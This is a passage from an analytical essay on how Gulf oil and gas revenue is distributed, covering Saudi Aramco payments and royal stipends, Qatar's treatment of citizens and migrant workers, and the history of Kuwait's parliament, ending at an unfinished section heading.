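Aramco pays the state a royalty on the oil it produces, whether or not it makes a profit, and income tax on its profits. It also pays dividends to its shareholders, and the state directly owns 81.48 percent of the shares, according to Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*. The last row of the table comes from the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report* for the end of 2025, and the other rows come from Aramco's financial statements.

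| Billion riyals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 176.5 | 197.3 |
| Royalties | 188.0 | 139.6 |
| Dividends to the state | 381.4 | 261.2 |
| Total that Aramco reports paying | 745.9 | 598.1 |
| Oil revenue in the state budget | 756.6 | 606.5 |

The two totals differ by less than 2 percent in both years, so the money that Aramco reports paying seems to reach the treasury. The treasury is also exposed to the oil price. When Aramco's average price fell by 14 percent in 2025, from $80.2 to $69.2 a barrel, the state's oil revenue fell by 20 percent. Most of the loss came from a special dividend linked to performance, which shrank from 162 billion riyals to 3 billion across all shareholders. The government alone decides how much oil Aramco may produce.

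The budget's oil revenue doesn't include the Aramco dividends paid to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main Saudi sovereign wealth fund. PIF and its companies own 16 percent of Aramco. At that share, they received about 51 billion of the 320 billion riyals that Aramco paid in dividends.

The other sum is the cost of cheap fuel. The government makes Aramco sell fuel at home for less than it could earn abroad, and compensates the company for the difference. Aramco recorded 111.9 billion riyals of this income in 2025. The entire subsidy line in the state budget was only 35.9 billion, too small to contain the compensation. Aramco probably deducts it from the tax it owes, in which case the country's largest subsidy would not appear in the budget.

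Oil supplied 55 percent of government revenue in 2025, just enough for Saudi Arabia to count as a rentier state by the usual definition. Taxes raised 389 billion riyals, or nearly 8 percent of GDP, well above the figure of less than 5 percent that Daoud gives for the Gulf as a whole. But some of this tax revenue comes indirectly from oil. When a teacher whose salary is partly funded by oil pays value-added tax, the ministry counts the tax as non-oil revenue.

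### An account for 2025

Adding the budget's oil revenue, the PIF's dividends and the fuel discount gives 770 billion riyals, or about $205 billion at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar. This is somewhat more than rent in the strict sense, because it includes a normal return on the state's investment in wells and refineries. Working out who received it takes several assumptions:

- Saudi Arabia has 20 million citizens. The official estimate for 2024 was 19.6 million, out of a population of about 35 million.
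- Oil pays for the same share of every budget item. It covered 44 percent of government spending in 2025, while taxes and other revenue covered 36 percent and borrowing covered 20 percent.
- Citizens receive 90 percent of public wages, and foreigners such as hospital staff receive the rest.
- Citizens use half of the discounted fuel. Foreign residents and businesses use the other half.
- The ruler can redirect anything the government has not committed to wages, social benefits or interest on its debt.

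The population and the division of wages and fuel are round guesses, but the totals come from published accounts.

| Use of the oil money | Billion riyals | Riyals per citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' public wages | 226 | 11,300 |
| Pensions, welfare and other social benefits | 43 | 2,200 |
| Citizens' share of cheap fuel | 56 | 2,800 |
| **Traceable to citizens** | **325** | **16,300** |
| Purchases, building projects, budget subsidies and other spending | 288 | 14,400 |
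| Dividends to the PIF | 51 | 2,600 |
| **Under the ruler's discretion** | **340** | **17,000** |
| Foreign employees' pay, interest, and fuel for foreigners and businesses | 105 | 5,200 |
| **Total** | **770** | **38,500** |

On these assumptions, about 42 percent of the oil money went to citizens in traceable forms, or roughly $4,300 per person. A slightly larger share went to uses the ruler could have changed.

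The citizens' share could be anywhere from about $580 to $9,600 per citizen. The low figure includes only social benefits, with wages treated as payment for work and fuel left out. The high figure is based on the assumption that oil pays for wages and benefits before anything else, and it includes all the cheap fuel. Money is interchangeable once it enters the treasury, so no accounting method can settle which figure is right. The total could also be too high. It would be 658 billion riyals if the government pays Aramco's compensation out of its reported oil revenue after all.

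The amount under the ruler's discretion depends just as much on how it is defined. Counting only the PIF's dividends and the oil-funded part of capital spending gives 125 billion riyals. Legally, it is the whole 770 billion, because the king can change wages and benefits by decree. The 340 billion is an estimate of what he could redirect without cutting anyone's pay. Some of that money reaches citizens, since it pays for medicines and school buildings as well as weapons.

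Citizens also benefit unequally, which the average does not show. Public salaries go only to government employees, who in the Gulf have more often been older men than women or young people. Cheap fuel is worth most to people with large houses and several cars. Equal cash payments would distribute the same money more fairly, but they would give a ruler fewer government jobs to hand out.

When oil revenue fell by 150 billion riyals in 2025, the government protected wages and social benefits, the payments people would miss first, more than capital spending. Public wages rose by 2 percent and social benefits fell by 2 percent, while capital spending fell by 12 percent. The government borrowed to cover the whole deficit of 277 billion riyals without drawing on its reserves, and public debt grew by a quarter.

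### What the royal family receives

The published budget has no line for the royal family. The best-known evidence of what the family receives is a November 1996 cable from the US embassy in Riyadh, "Saudi Royal Wealth: Where do they get all that money?", which WikiLeaks later released. According to the cable, an office in the finance ministry paid every member of the family a monthly stipend. Surviving sons of King Abdulaziz, the kingdom's founder, received up to $270,000 a month, grandsons about $27,000, and the most distant relatives about $800. Princes could also get bonuses for marrying or building a palace.

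The embassy put the total at about $2 billion a year, when the state budget was about $40 billion. This figure covers only the stipends, although a Reuters report, reprinted in several outlets including the Tehran Times (*Royal family costs Saudi Arabia $2 billion a year*), treated it as the family's total cost. According to WL Central's *Grifters of 'Al Saud, Inc.'* (2011), the embassy also reported that revenue from a million barrels of oil a day went entirely to "five or six princes". At the 1996 price of around $20 a barrel, that would have been about $7 billion a year, more than three times the cost of the stipends. Some princes also borrowed from banks and did not repay the loans, according to Gulf News's version of the Reuters report.

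The stipend figures seem more reliable than the claim about the million barrels, because the stipends had fixed rates and a paying office, so diplomats could plausibly learn the amounts. The million barrels sounds more like palace rumor, although American diplomats took the problem seriously enough to put curbing royal excess at the top of the kingdom's priorities. That much oil would be worth about 95 billion riyals a year today, and its diversion would be hard to hide from Aramco's auditors. Inflated contracts and gifts of land would be much easier to hide, because they occur after the money has left the treasury.

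Nobody outside the government knows what the stipends cost now. If they have only kept up with American inflation, they cost about 15 billion riyals ($4 billion) a year. If they still take 5 percent of the budget, they cost about 69 billion riyals. Both figures could be wrong, because the family has grown and King Abdullah, who reigned from 2005 to 2015, reduced some of its privileges. The stipends are very generous to the people who get them, but even the higher figure is only about a fifth of the oil money traceable to citizens.

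The stipends make more sense as payments for the support a king needs to stay in power. Saudi law reserves the throne for the founder's male descendants, and for decades senior princes divided the main ministries among themselves and settled the succession by consensus. A king could lose power to his relatives much more easily than to the public. In 1964 senior princes, with the approval of religious scholars, deposed King Saud and replaced him with his brother Faisal. Stipends gave thousands of relatives, including those with no hope of office, a reason to keep the system going.

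Mohammed bin Salman has made that coalition smaller. In June 2017 he replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince. That November his government held princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh on accusations of corruption. The government said it recovered more than 400 billion riyals in settlements, mostly in property and other assets. In January 2018 the authorities arrested eleven princes. The attorney general said they had gathered at a palace to protest against an order that stopped the state from paying their electricity and water bills. These events fit Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's point that a member of a small coalition has much to lose, and they show that being royal no longer guarantees membership.

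### Who controls the funds

The PIF held about $900 billion in assets at the end of 2024. It was a fairly low-profile part of the finance ministry until 2015, when King Salman moved it under the Council of Economic and Development Affairs. The crown prince chairs the council (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Crown Prince*, 2026) and the fund's board. The fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has also chaired Aramco since 2019. The same small group has therefore overseen the company that pays the dividends, the fund that receives some of them and the budget that receives most of the rest.

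Outsiders can see part of what the fund does. Because it sells bonds abroad, it publishes annual accounts audited by private accountants. American regulations also require it to disclose its holdings of US-listed shares. The accountants can establish whether the accounts are accurate, but not whether a new city in the desert was a sensible use of the money. The state's own auditor, the General Court of Audit, reports to the king. The appointed Consultative Council cannot block an investment or dismiss the fund's board.

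Investing the oil money also changes who benefits from it. The crown prince's aim was to live off investment returns from abroad, but about four-fifths of the fund's portfolio was inside Saudi Arabia by 2024. Domestic projects can create jobs and contracts that help a ruler co-opt people, but they are less useful if he wants income independent of his own country, because what they earn depends on a Saudi economy that oil still drives.

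The other large Gulf funds disclose less. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, whose chairman is a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, publishes its 20- and 30-year returns and the ranges within which it allocates its investments, but not its total assets. A 1982 law prohibits the Kuwait Investment Authority from disclosing information about its work to the public.

Yet Kuwait's fund faced the strongest domestic check of the three until the emir suspended the country's elected parliament in 2024. The finance minister chairs the fund's board, and the fund had to report in private to the cabinet and to parliament, whose audit bureau could inspect it. How much a fund publishes therefore does not determine whether it answers to citizens. The PIF discloses more to foreign investors than Kuwait's fund discloses to anyone, but no Saudi institution outside the ruler's control can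 act on that information. Norway's fund publishes every holding and also answers to an elected parliament.

### Benefits that change by decree

Benefits are less secure when the oil price is low. After the price fell in 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia was two years from going "completely broke", according to an account that Daoud cites. In September 2016 the king cut ministers' salaries by 20 percent and cancelled many bonuses and allowances for public employees. At the time, the government employed about two-thirds of working Saudis, and allowances made up as much as 30 percent of some employees' pay.

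The cuts lasted seven months. On 22 April 2017 another royal decree restored the allowances and gave soldiers fighting in Yemen two months' extra pay. The government attributed this to improved finances, and its first-quarter deficit was less than half of what it had forecast. But oil still sold for only about half its price in early 2014, and the year's budget had a large deficit. Saudis had been complaining about the cuts on social media, where activists had called for protests on 21 April, the day before the decree.

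In its next round of austerity, the government instead began compensating households before it raised prices. In December 2017 it made the first payments from the Citizen's Account, a monthly transfer to low- and middle-income households meant to offset higher fuel prices and new taxes. On 1 January 2018 it introduced a 5 percent value-added tax and raised the price of petrol. Within a week the king ordered a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals a month for public employees and smaller sums for pensioners and students. Officials put the cost at more than 50 billion riyals a year.

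The government cancelled that allowance in May 2020, after the pandemic had more than halved the oil price, and announced that value-added tax would triple to 15 percent in July. Unlike the 2016 cuts, neither decision was reversed. In 2025 taxes on goods and services, which also include a levy on foreign workers, raised 294 billion riyals, nearly half as much as oil. The Citizen's Account remained in place and was paying roughly 3 billion riyals a month to about 10 million people.

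The restoration of public employees' allowances in 2017 is the best evidence that an absolute ruler has informal limits. No court or parliament could have restored them, so the decision must have come from inside the palace. The king may have feared unrest, although the protests that activists had called for barely happened. He may instead have wanted to smooth a change in the succession. Two months later his son became crown prince, ahead of an older cousin with strong support in the security services, and public employees include soldiers and police. Both explanations are plausible, but the first implies that citizens had some influence over the king, while the second implies that they benefited from a contest within his family.

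The events of 2020 suggest that the limit was weak. By then the crown prince had no serious rival, many likely critics were in prison, and the pandemic gave the government a good excuse. Public employees lost an allowance, everyone paid more tax, and the king did not back down. Citizens' influence in 2017 depended on favourable conditions and fell far short of a political voice. It could delay a cut or win some compensation, but citizens could not enforce it once conditions changed.

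Turkmenistan, a gas exporter in Central Asia, shows how far such a reversal can go. In 1993 its president, Saparmurat Niyazov, granted every household free gas, electricity and water up to a limit, which was eventually 50 cubic metres of gas and 35 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, and 250 litres of water a day, for each person. In 2006 his government promised to continue the benefit until 2030, but he died that December. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, cut the free supplies in stages and ended them on 1 January 2019. By then Russia had stopped buying Turkmen gas and a payment dispute had halted sales to Iran, leaving China as almost the only large customer.

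No mass protest followed, and the government did not restore the benefit. This is weak evidence about what Turkmens thought, because independent reporters can hardly work there and open protest is very dangerous. It is stronger evidence that the promise was unreliable, since a benefit that had lasted 25 years and was officially guaranteed for another 11 ended when a new ruler decided he could no longer afford it. It is also evidence that taking away an established benefit is not always too risky for a ruler. In 2017, Saudi Arabia's king had more money and needed the loyalty of more people.

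### The conflict of 2026

At the start of 2026, oil prices were too low to balance Saudi Arabia's budget. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the government needs oil at $97 a barrel to cover its spending, according to Gulf Times, while Aramco received $69 in 2025. Then Iran attacked the Gulf states, and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, closed to normal traffic.

MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that oil prices rose sharply, averaging $88.7 a barrel for the first nine months of the year, while Saudi production fell from 9.3 million barrels a day to 7.9 million. Saudi Arabia could keep exporting because it has a pipeline to the Red Sea. The higher price more than made up for the lost barrels, and the government expects revenue of 1.191 trillion riyals for the year, 3.7 percent more than it had budgeted.

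Spending is set to exceed its budget by 9.4 percent, and revenue by much less. In the first quarter, the Saudi Ministry of Finance recorded a deficit of 126 billion riyals, three-quarters of what it had planned for the whole year. MEED attributes the overspending to food stockpiles, support for public service companies and military plans that the government brought forward. The 2026 deficit is now expected to be 245 billion riyals, or 4.9 percent of GDP, up from the planned 165 billion.

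Citizens seem to have kept most of their benefits in 2026. The 2027 budget, which the cabinet approved on 24 November, is less generous:

| Billion riyals | Spent in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Budget for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 249 | 254 | 263 |
| Health and social development | 279 | 304 | 256 |
| Education | 212 | 205 | 195 |
| Total spending | 1,388 | 1,436 | 1,392 |
| Deficit | 277 | 245 | 191 |

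Military spending is due to overtake spending on health and social development, and the government plans to cut utility subsidies while its financing costs rise by 31 percent. But Saudi budgets are a poor guide to actual spending. In 2025 the government exceeded its education budget by 6 percent and its health and social budget by 7 percent. If it overspends by the same percentages in 2027, education spending will be slightly higher than in 2026, and the cut in health and social spending will be about two-fifths smaller than planned.

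The government has room to borrow for a while. Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*, reports that the government expects several years of wider deficits and that its debt could pass a ceiling of 40 percent of GDP before 2030 if growth doesn't improve. The finance minister said in November that the government had no need to draw on its reserves, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026). But the conflict had not ended, and Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) describes repeated missile and drone attacks on the kingdom in the weeks around the budget by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

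The closure of the strait affected the other Gulf states differently. Oman's main ports lie outside it, and the United Arab Emirates can send part of its oil by pipeline to a port on the Gulf of Oman. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no comparable route, so a higher price helps them little when their tankers cannot leave. Kuwait and Qatar can pay salaries and subsidies from their large foreign funds during a long closure. Bahrain has heavy debts and much smaller savings, and has relied on support from its richer neighbours before.

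## Qatar: large benefits for a small number of citizens

The Saudi estimate divided the oil money among 20 million citizens and left out about 15 million foreign residents, because Gulf governments give most of their benefits to citizens. In Qatar, a small peninsula that depends on natural gas, the same method leaves out almost nine in ten residents. How generous its emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appears therefore depends heavily on whether foreign residents are counted.

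### Citizens and residents

Qatar had 3,214,609 residents at the end of December 2025 (Bolorunduro, *Qatar's population hits 3.2 million in December*, 2026). The government does not publish how many of them are citizens. GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration, estimates in *Qatar* that there were 340,349 citizens in December 2020, based on a labour force survey and official age tables. Al-Monitor's *Qatar votes overwhelmingly to scrap legislative polls* (2024) puts the number at roughly 380,000, or 12 percent of residents. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Qatar* (2026) puts migrants at more than 91 percent, but that would leave fewer than 290,000 citizens, which would mean their number had fallen since 2020.

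The table uses GLMM's *GCC* (2026) for the totals and for the four states that publish a breakdown. The Emirati row extends GLMM's estimate for 2022, and the Qatari row uses the figure of 380,000.

| 2024 | Residents | Citizens | Citizens' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 5.2 million | 3.0 million | 57% |
| Saudi Arabia | 35.3 million | 19.6 million | 56% |
| Bahrain | 1.6 million | 0.74 million | 47% |
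| Kuwait | 4.9 million | 1.6 million | 32% |
| United Arab Emirates | 11.3 million | about 1.4 million | about 12% |
| Qatar | 3.1 million | about 0.38 million | about 12% |

Qataris were already a minority in 1986, at 27 percent of 373,000 residents. By 2020 their number had more than tripled, but there were nine times as many foreigners as in 1986.

Qatar's oil and gas revenue per person varies greatly depending on which population is counted. The budget received QR166.3 billion from oil and gas in 2025, or $45.7 billion at the fixed rate of 3.64 riyals to the dollar. The Peninsula's *Qatar announces budget for Q1 2025; total revenues reach QR49.4bn* (2025) gives QR42.5 billion for the first quarter. The Ministry of Finance's *Executive Summary The Second Quarter of 2025* gives QR34.0 billion for the second, and its later summaries give QR43.4 billion for the third and QR46.4 billion for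 the fourth.

- Per resident: QR166.3 billion ÷ 3.21 million = QR51,700, or about $14,200.
- Per citizen: QR166.3 billion ÷ 380,000 = QR438,000, or about $120,000.

Saudi Arabia's oil revenue in the same year came to about $8,000 per citizen. The Qatari state has $120,000 to spend for each citizen, although citizens do not receive all of it directly because it also pays for roads, soldiers and foreign staff. If the money were shared equally among all residents, each citizen's share would fall by 88 percent.

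### What each group receives

Most of the entries below come from Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026), a German foundation's assessment of Qatar. The entry on citizens' housing also draws on Human Rights Watch's *Qatar election law exposes discriminatory citizenship* (2021).

| | Citizen | Low-paid migrant worker |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Good chance of a secure, well-paid government job, often without a degree | Private or domestic work, with a minimum wage of QR1,000 ($274) a month plus food and housing allowances |
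| Housing | Generous loans; for "native" citizens, a house or money to buy land | Often a labour camp outside the city |
| Health care | Free | Small charge |
| Education | Free, with grants for study abroad | Subsidised |
| Water and electricity | Free | Subsidised |

Retired public employees also get a pension of at least QR15,000 a month, 15 times the minimum wage for a migrant worker. The government recently raised the minimum pension age from 40 to 50. Foreign engineers and bankers earn more than the minimum wage, as do many labourers. When Qatar introduced its current minimum wage in 2021, about 400,000 workers benefited, a fifth of the private workforce.

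The state could afford to narrow the gap. Bertelsmann Stiftung estimates that about 2 million temporary workers live on the margins of society. Paying each of them another QR1,000 a month would cost QR24 billion a year, or 14 percent of 2025 oil and gas revenue.

The war of 2026 greatly reduced the state's income. In the third quarter the state collected QR10.7 billion from oil and gas, a quarter of what it had collected a year earlier and less than the QR16.9 billion it spent on salaries, according to The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026). Euronews' *Qatar’s budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption* (2026) reports that the government had said its cuts to operating spending would exclude salaries and capital projects. Yet spending on major capital projects was about 45 percent lower than a year earlier, while spending on salaries was only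 about 2 percent lower. Migrants do most of the building and may lose their right to stay if they lose their jobs, so they probably bore more of the cuts than citizens did, although budget figures alone cannot establish this.

### How kafala works

In Qatar, kafala, the sponsorship system for foreign workers, traditionally worked like this:

1. A recruiter in a country such as Nepal or Bangladesh finds the worker a job, often for a large fee that the worker borrows.
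2. A Qatari citizen or company sponsors the worker's visa and takes legal and economic responsibility for him.
3. If he wants to change jobs, he needs a no-objection certificate from the sponsor.
4. If he wants to go home, he needs the sponsor's agreement to an exit permit.
5. If he walks out anyway, the sponsor can report him for "absconding", and he risks arrest and deportation.

A worker must therefore bring a wage complaint against the person who controls his residency. The Carnegie Endowment lists wage theft, confiscated passports and substandard dormitories among the common grievances.

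Qatar officially abolished kafala in 2016, but Bertelsmann Stiftung dates the first significant changes to 2020, when the country was under foreign pressure ahead of the 2022 football World Cup. Qatar became the first Gulf Arab state to let workers change jobs mid-contract without their employer's permission. *Labour Reform*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, also lists the end of exit permits and the creation of committees meant to settle labour disputes within three weeks. In 2021 the government introduced the higher minimum wage and restricted outdoor work in summer.

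The restriction on summer work is the reform best supported by evidence. Within two years, hospitals were seeing 77 percent fewer patients with heat-related disorders, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that advised Qatar on the reforms. The end of World Cup construction may explain some of that drop.

The freedom to change jobs has fared worse. Human Rights Watch finds that workers still need a signed letter from their old employer approving their resignation, much like a no-objection certificate. Absconding is still a crime, even for workers escaping abuse, and employers who keep passports or charge illegal recruitment fees mostly go unpunished. Qatar's Wage Protection System monitors pay, but according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO report on its cooperation with Govt of Qatar*, it cannot detect when an employer pays less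 than the contract specifies.

Nobody has published a reliable rate of abuse. *Qatar’s performance reports on labour law reforms raises concern* (2023), by the advocacy group Migrant-Rights.org, contrasts the ILO's progress report with much bleaker findings from Amnesty International. The ILO helped design the reforms and has some interest in their success. Amnesty relied on workers' testimony, and people with grievances may be more likely to testify. Both accounts could be right, since a government can pass a good law without enforcing it.

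Workers' deaths are even harder to count. *Kafala system and migrant workers rights in the Gulf countries* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026) describes officials attributing them to "natural causes" or "cardiac arrest" without further examination. Families then have little basis for claiming compensation.

In June 2024 the Shura Council, Qatar's advisory legislature, decided that foreign workers should get their employer's approval at least five days before leaving the country. Bertelsmann Stiftung treats this as the return of the exit permit. Human Rights Watch does not mention the requirement in its account of 2025, so the decision may not have taken full effect. Businessmen had resisted the reforms all along, and foreign attention faded after the World Cup. Migrants could do little to defend their gains, because they are not allowed to strike and the only trade union excludes non-citizens.

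### Original and naturalised Qataris

Citizens also have unequal status. The 2005 nationality law recognises families who settled in the country before 1930 as "native", or original, Qataris, along with people whose Qatari origins the emir confirms by decree. Other citizens are naturalised, and their children inherit that status even if born in Qatar.

Naturalised citizens must wait 15 years before they can apply for a housing loan, and they cannot receive the house or land money available to original citizens. For the first five years they do not have equal rights to work. The state can also revoke their citizenship more easily. Passports do not show whether a citizen is naturalised, and according to Human Rights Watch, people often discover their classification only when an official refuses them a benefit. They have no way to challenge the classification.

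The residence test is especially hard for the Al Murra to meet. They are a large, traditionally semi-nomadic tribe, and herding families are less likely than townspeople to have a settled home on record. The tribe also has a long history of conflict with the ruling family. In 1996, the government began stripping families in the tribe's Ghufran clan of their citizenship. Some later recovered it but were classed as naturalised, while others are still stateless.

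### The election of 2021

These categories became a public issue when Qatar held its first legislative election, in October 2021. Voters were to choose 30 of the Shura Council's 45 members, and the emir would appoint the other 15. Only original Qataris could stand. Naturalised citizens could vote only if they could prove that their grandfathers were born in Qatar. Gulf News' *Qatar emir pledges equal citizenship after vote controversy* explains that candidates had to run where their family or tribe had lived in the 1930s, based on data the British authorities compiled at the time.

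On paper, the elected council had real power to dismiss ministers and reject the budget, but it had no authority over the bodies that set defence, security, economic and investment policy, and the emir kept a veto. It would have had little control over the gas money.

In August, when officials rejected their applications to register, members of the Al Murra held sit-ins near Doha, the capital. They told Human Rights Watch that security forces had arrested at least 15 people. The government said it had summoned only a small number, for offences that included incitement to violence. The protests ended after four days, when, according to tribe members, the emir promised to consider their demands. Yet in May 2022 two members of the tribe and a poet received life sentences over the protests, and another member received 15 years.

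### The referendum of 2024

The emir had promised to make citizens equal, and in October 2024 he proposed ending Shura Council elections as part of this. On 5 November citizens approved a package that revised 14 articles of the constitution, added two and removed three, and the emir now appoints the whole council. Turnout was 84 percent, and 90.6 percent of valid votes were in favour, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional referendum ends Shura Council elections* (2024).

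Sheikh Tamim said he was putting "our unity and cohesion above any other consideration". He had called the elections an "experiment", according to The National's *Qataris vote in favour of ending Shura Council elections* (2024). He also argued that appointment would not reduce the council's powers, since it was "not a representative parliament in a democratic system". This describes the council fairly accurately, but it does not explain why citizens should lose the little influence they had over it.

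GCHR's *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens’ right to political participation* (2024) rejects the change as unlawful, and its *Protect citizens’ political rights and restore election of Shura council members* calls for the elections to return. Excluding naturalised citizens had caused much of the division, and the emir could have ended that exclusion and kept the vote. In 2021, Human Rights Watch had asked for full rights for all citizens. The emir may still have been right that elections would divide the tribes. PBS's *In modest step, Qatar holds its 1st legislative council vote* found that in several districts nearly all the candidates came from a single family or tribe.

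The official result probably overstates how many Qataris wanted to give up elections. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* describes how the same package removed the requirement that council members be original Qataris. Naturalised citizens who wanted the right to serve therefore had to vote to give up elections. Criticising the emir is also a crime. But a January 2023 survey of young Qataris suggests some real support. In it, 51 percent chose stability and security as their most important civic value, while 12 percent chose giving people more say in government decisions.

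The amendments seem to have equalised eligibility for office more than material benefits. Bertelsmann Stiftung writes that they abolished the division between the two kinds of citizen, but says in the same report that naturalised Qataris still lack automatic access to the full range of benefits.

### Who decides who counts

A ruler who shares wealth widely among citizens can still limit how many people receive it, because he also decides who is a citizen. Qatari law allows at most 50 naturalisations a year. At that rate, naturalising the foreigners who live in Qatar now would take about 57,000 years. If citizens split the oil and gas revenue equally, 50 new citizens would reduce each existing citizen's share by about QR58 ($16) a year, which is too little to explain so low a limit. The government may worry more about the precedent, since naturalising all foreign residents would be very expensive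 for existing citizens.

Generous benefits can make it harder to extend citizenship to more people. The more a citizen receives, the more he stands to lose if others qualify, and employers also profit from workers who cannot easily quit. Noncitizens cannot vote. They outnumber citizens by more than seven to one, but the state can deport them, so they are unlikely to form the kind of movement that Eibl and Hertog think makes an oil ruler share wealth. Citizens can also lose their citizenship, as the Ghufran did and, more recently, many Kuwaitis.

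### Whether migrants can simply leave

One defence of this arrangement is that migrants choose to come, presumably because they expect to earn more than at home, and can leave if they are unhappy. This argument is serious because Qatar would admit far fewer people if it had to give every newcomer a citizen's benefits, and many of those it turned away would be worse off.

But the argument applies only to terms that workers accepted. Someone who agreed to QR1,500 a month and receives QR1,000 did not accept the lower wage. Debt also makes leaving difficult. Wikipedia's *Demographics of Qatar* gives recruitment charges of $600 to $5,000, or roughly two to eighteen months of the minimum wage, and a worker who goes home early may still owe the money. Being free to change employers would help workers more than being free to leave Qatar, because bad employers would then lose workers to better ones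 nearby. But employers can still obstruct a job change by refusing to sign a letter.

The defence doesn't apply to people who never chose to come. The stateless Ghufran belong to families that were Qatari until the government took away their citizenship. They lack access to work, education and health care in Qatar, and they are not citizens of any other country.

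## Kuwait: an elected parliament and its suspension

In Kuwait, a small state at the head of the Gulf, citizens elected a parliament for most of six decades, and its members could question ministers in public and vote them out of office. Qatar's emir, by contrast, abolished elections after a single vote for a weak council. Rentier theory has trouble explaining Kuwait's parliament, because the state has long lived on oil. According to al Khouri's *Kuwait* (2008), government revenue nearly tripled during an oil boom, from $23.1 billion in 2003/4 to $67.3 billion in 2007/8, and oil's share of it rose from 89 to 93 percent. By the theory's logic, a ruler with that much new money should have had less need of a parliament. Yet in May 2008 about 70 percent of voters turned out for a lively election, and members went on asking ministers about corruption.

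Al Khouri thought wealth might help sustain the parliament, since a rich government can keep order without much repression. But neighbouring rulers were also rich and allowed no similar parliament. In May 2024 a new emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad Al Sabah, suspended the parliament by decree, and hardly anyone protested. Kuwait now fits the theory's prediction better than it did in 2008, but the theory still leaves much of the previous sixty years unexplained.

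### Merchants, Iraq and the constitution of 1962

Before oil, the ruling Al Sabah family depended on customs duties and on loans from the merchants who ran the pearling fleet and the sea trade. These merchants could take their boats elsewhere, and in 1910 several of the richest moved to Bahrain to protest new taxes. The ruler had to back down to get them to return.

The merchants also wanted a formal say. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* traces Kuwait's parliament to a consultative council of 1921 and a stronger legislative council of 1938. Leading merchants were behind both. The first soon collapsed in personal rivalries. The second tried to take control of the state's finances, including the oil company's early payments, and the ruler shut it down by force within months. Its chairman, Abdullah al-Salim, came from the ruling family and was himself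 ruler when Kuwait became independent in 1961.

By the time Kuwait adopted its constitution, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. He bought land from notable families at inflated prices, and many of them had accepted wealth in place of political influence. The constitution was therefore only partly the merchants' achievement. Reformers such as Ahmad al-Khatib, an Arab nationalist and one of Kuwait's first doctors, also pushed for an elected assembly. Within days of Kuwait's independence, Iraq claimed the country as its own territory, and British troops had to return. This gave the ruler good reason to show that Kuwaitis wanted their country to exist. The political scientist Michael Herb gives the Iraqi threat much of the credit for Kuwait's parliament.

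According to the Carnegie Endowment, citizens elected two-thirds of the assembly that drafted the constitution, and the remaining third came from the ruling family. The emir approved the text in November 1962, and Kuwaitis elected the first National Assembly in January 1963.

### What the Assembly could do

The table below shows how the constitution divides power. Most of the information comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Kuwait* (2025), a briefing for the United States Congress.

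| | The emir and his government | The National Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | The emir appoints a prime minister, who picks the cabinet | Has no vote on appointments, but can question ministers and remove them |
| Laws | Can propose, sign or send back bills | Can propose bills; no bill becomes law without its approval |
| Money | Collect the oil revenue and write the budget | Approves the budget, but last year's stays in force if it refuses |
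| Succession | The emir nominates a crown prince | Approves the nominee by majority vote |
| Force and courts | The emir commands the armed forces and appoints all judges | No role |
| Dissolution | The emir can dissolve the Assembly | An election must follow within two months |

Citizens elected 50 members of the Assembly, and up to 15 ministers sat and voted alongside them. If all 65 voted, a bill that the cabinet opposed needed the support of 33 of the 50 elected members. Ministers could not vote on confidence in a colleague, so 26 elected members were enough to remove a minister, and any member could demand to question one. These rules made it much easier for members to attack the government than to pass their own programme. Members could also declare that they were unable to work with the prime minister. The emir then had to replace him or call an election, and if the new Assembly repeated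 the declaration, the prime minister had to leave office.

The Assembly is the only parliament in the Gulf that has ever helped decide who rules. In January 2006 it used this power, its greatest, when members voted to remove a new emir, Saad al-Abdullah, because he was too ill to rule. The vote let the prime minister, Sabah al-Ahmad, take the throne.

### The suspensions of 1976 and 1986

Emirs had twice shut the Assembly down without calling the election that the constitution required, as New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait’s Parliament* describes. In 1976 the official reason was tension between the government and the Assembly elected the year before, but two powerful sheikhs were also competing to become crown prince. Newspapers and civic groups objected, and after the Iranian revolution of 1979 a strong movement emerged among Kuwait's Shia minority. The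 government restored the Assembly in the hope of calming things down, but first it redrew the electoral districts to weaken the opposition. Kuwaitis voted again in 1981.

The suspension of 1986 followed a financial scandal. An unofficial stock market, the Souq al-Manakh, had collapsed in 1982, leaving investors with post-dated cheques worth about $94 billion. The Assembly elected in 1985 forced out the justice minister, a member of the ruling family, within a month. It then won the right to inspect the central bank's records from the time of the crash. The emir dissolved the Assembly on 3 July 1986, before members could inspect the records.

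A large pro-democracy movement campaigned unsuccessfully for parliament's return in 1989 and 1990. After Iraq invaded, the exiled ruling family met opposition leaders and other prominent Kuwaitis in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in October 1990 and promised to restore the constitution in return for their support. The United States, which led the war to expel the Iraqi army, also pressed the emir to keep this promise, and Kuwait held an election in October 1992.

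At Jeddah the emir no longer controlled Kuwait, but its foreign investments paid for his government in exile. He needed Kuwaitis to say publicly that he was their rightful ruler. Rentier theory largely leaves out this kind of dependence because the theory is mostly about who funds the state.

### Members against ministers

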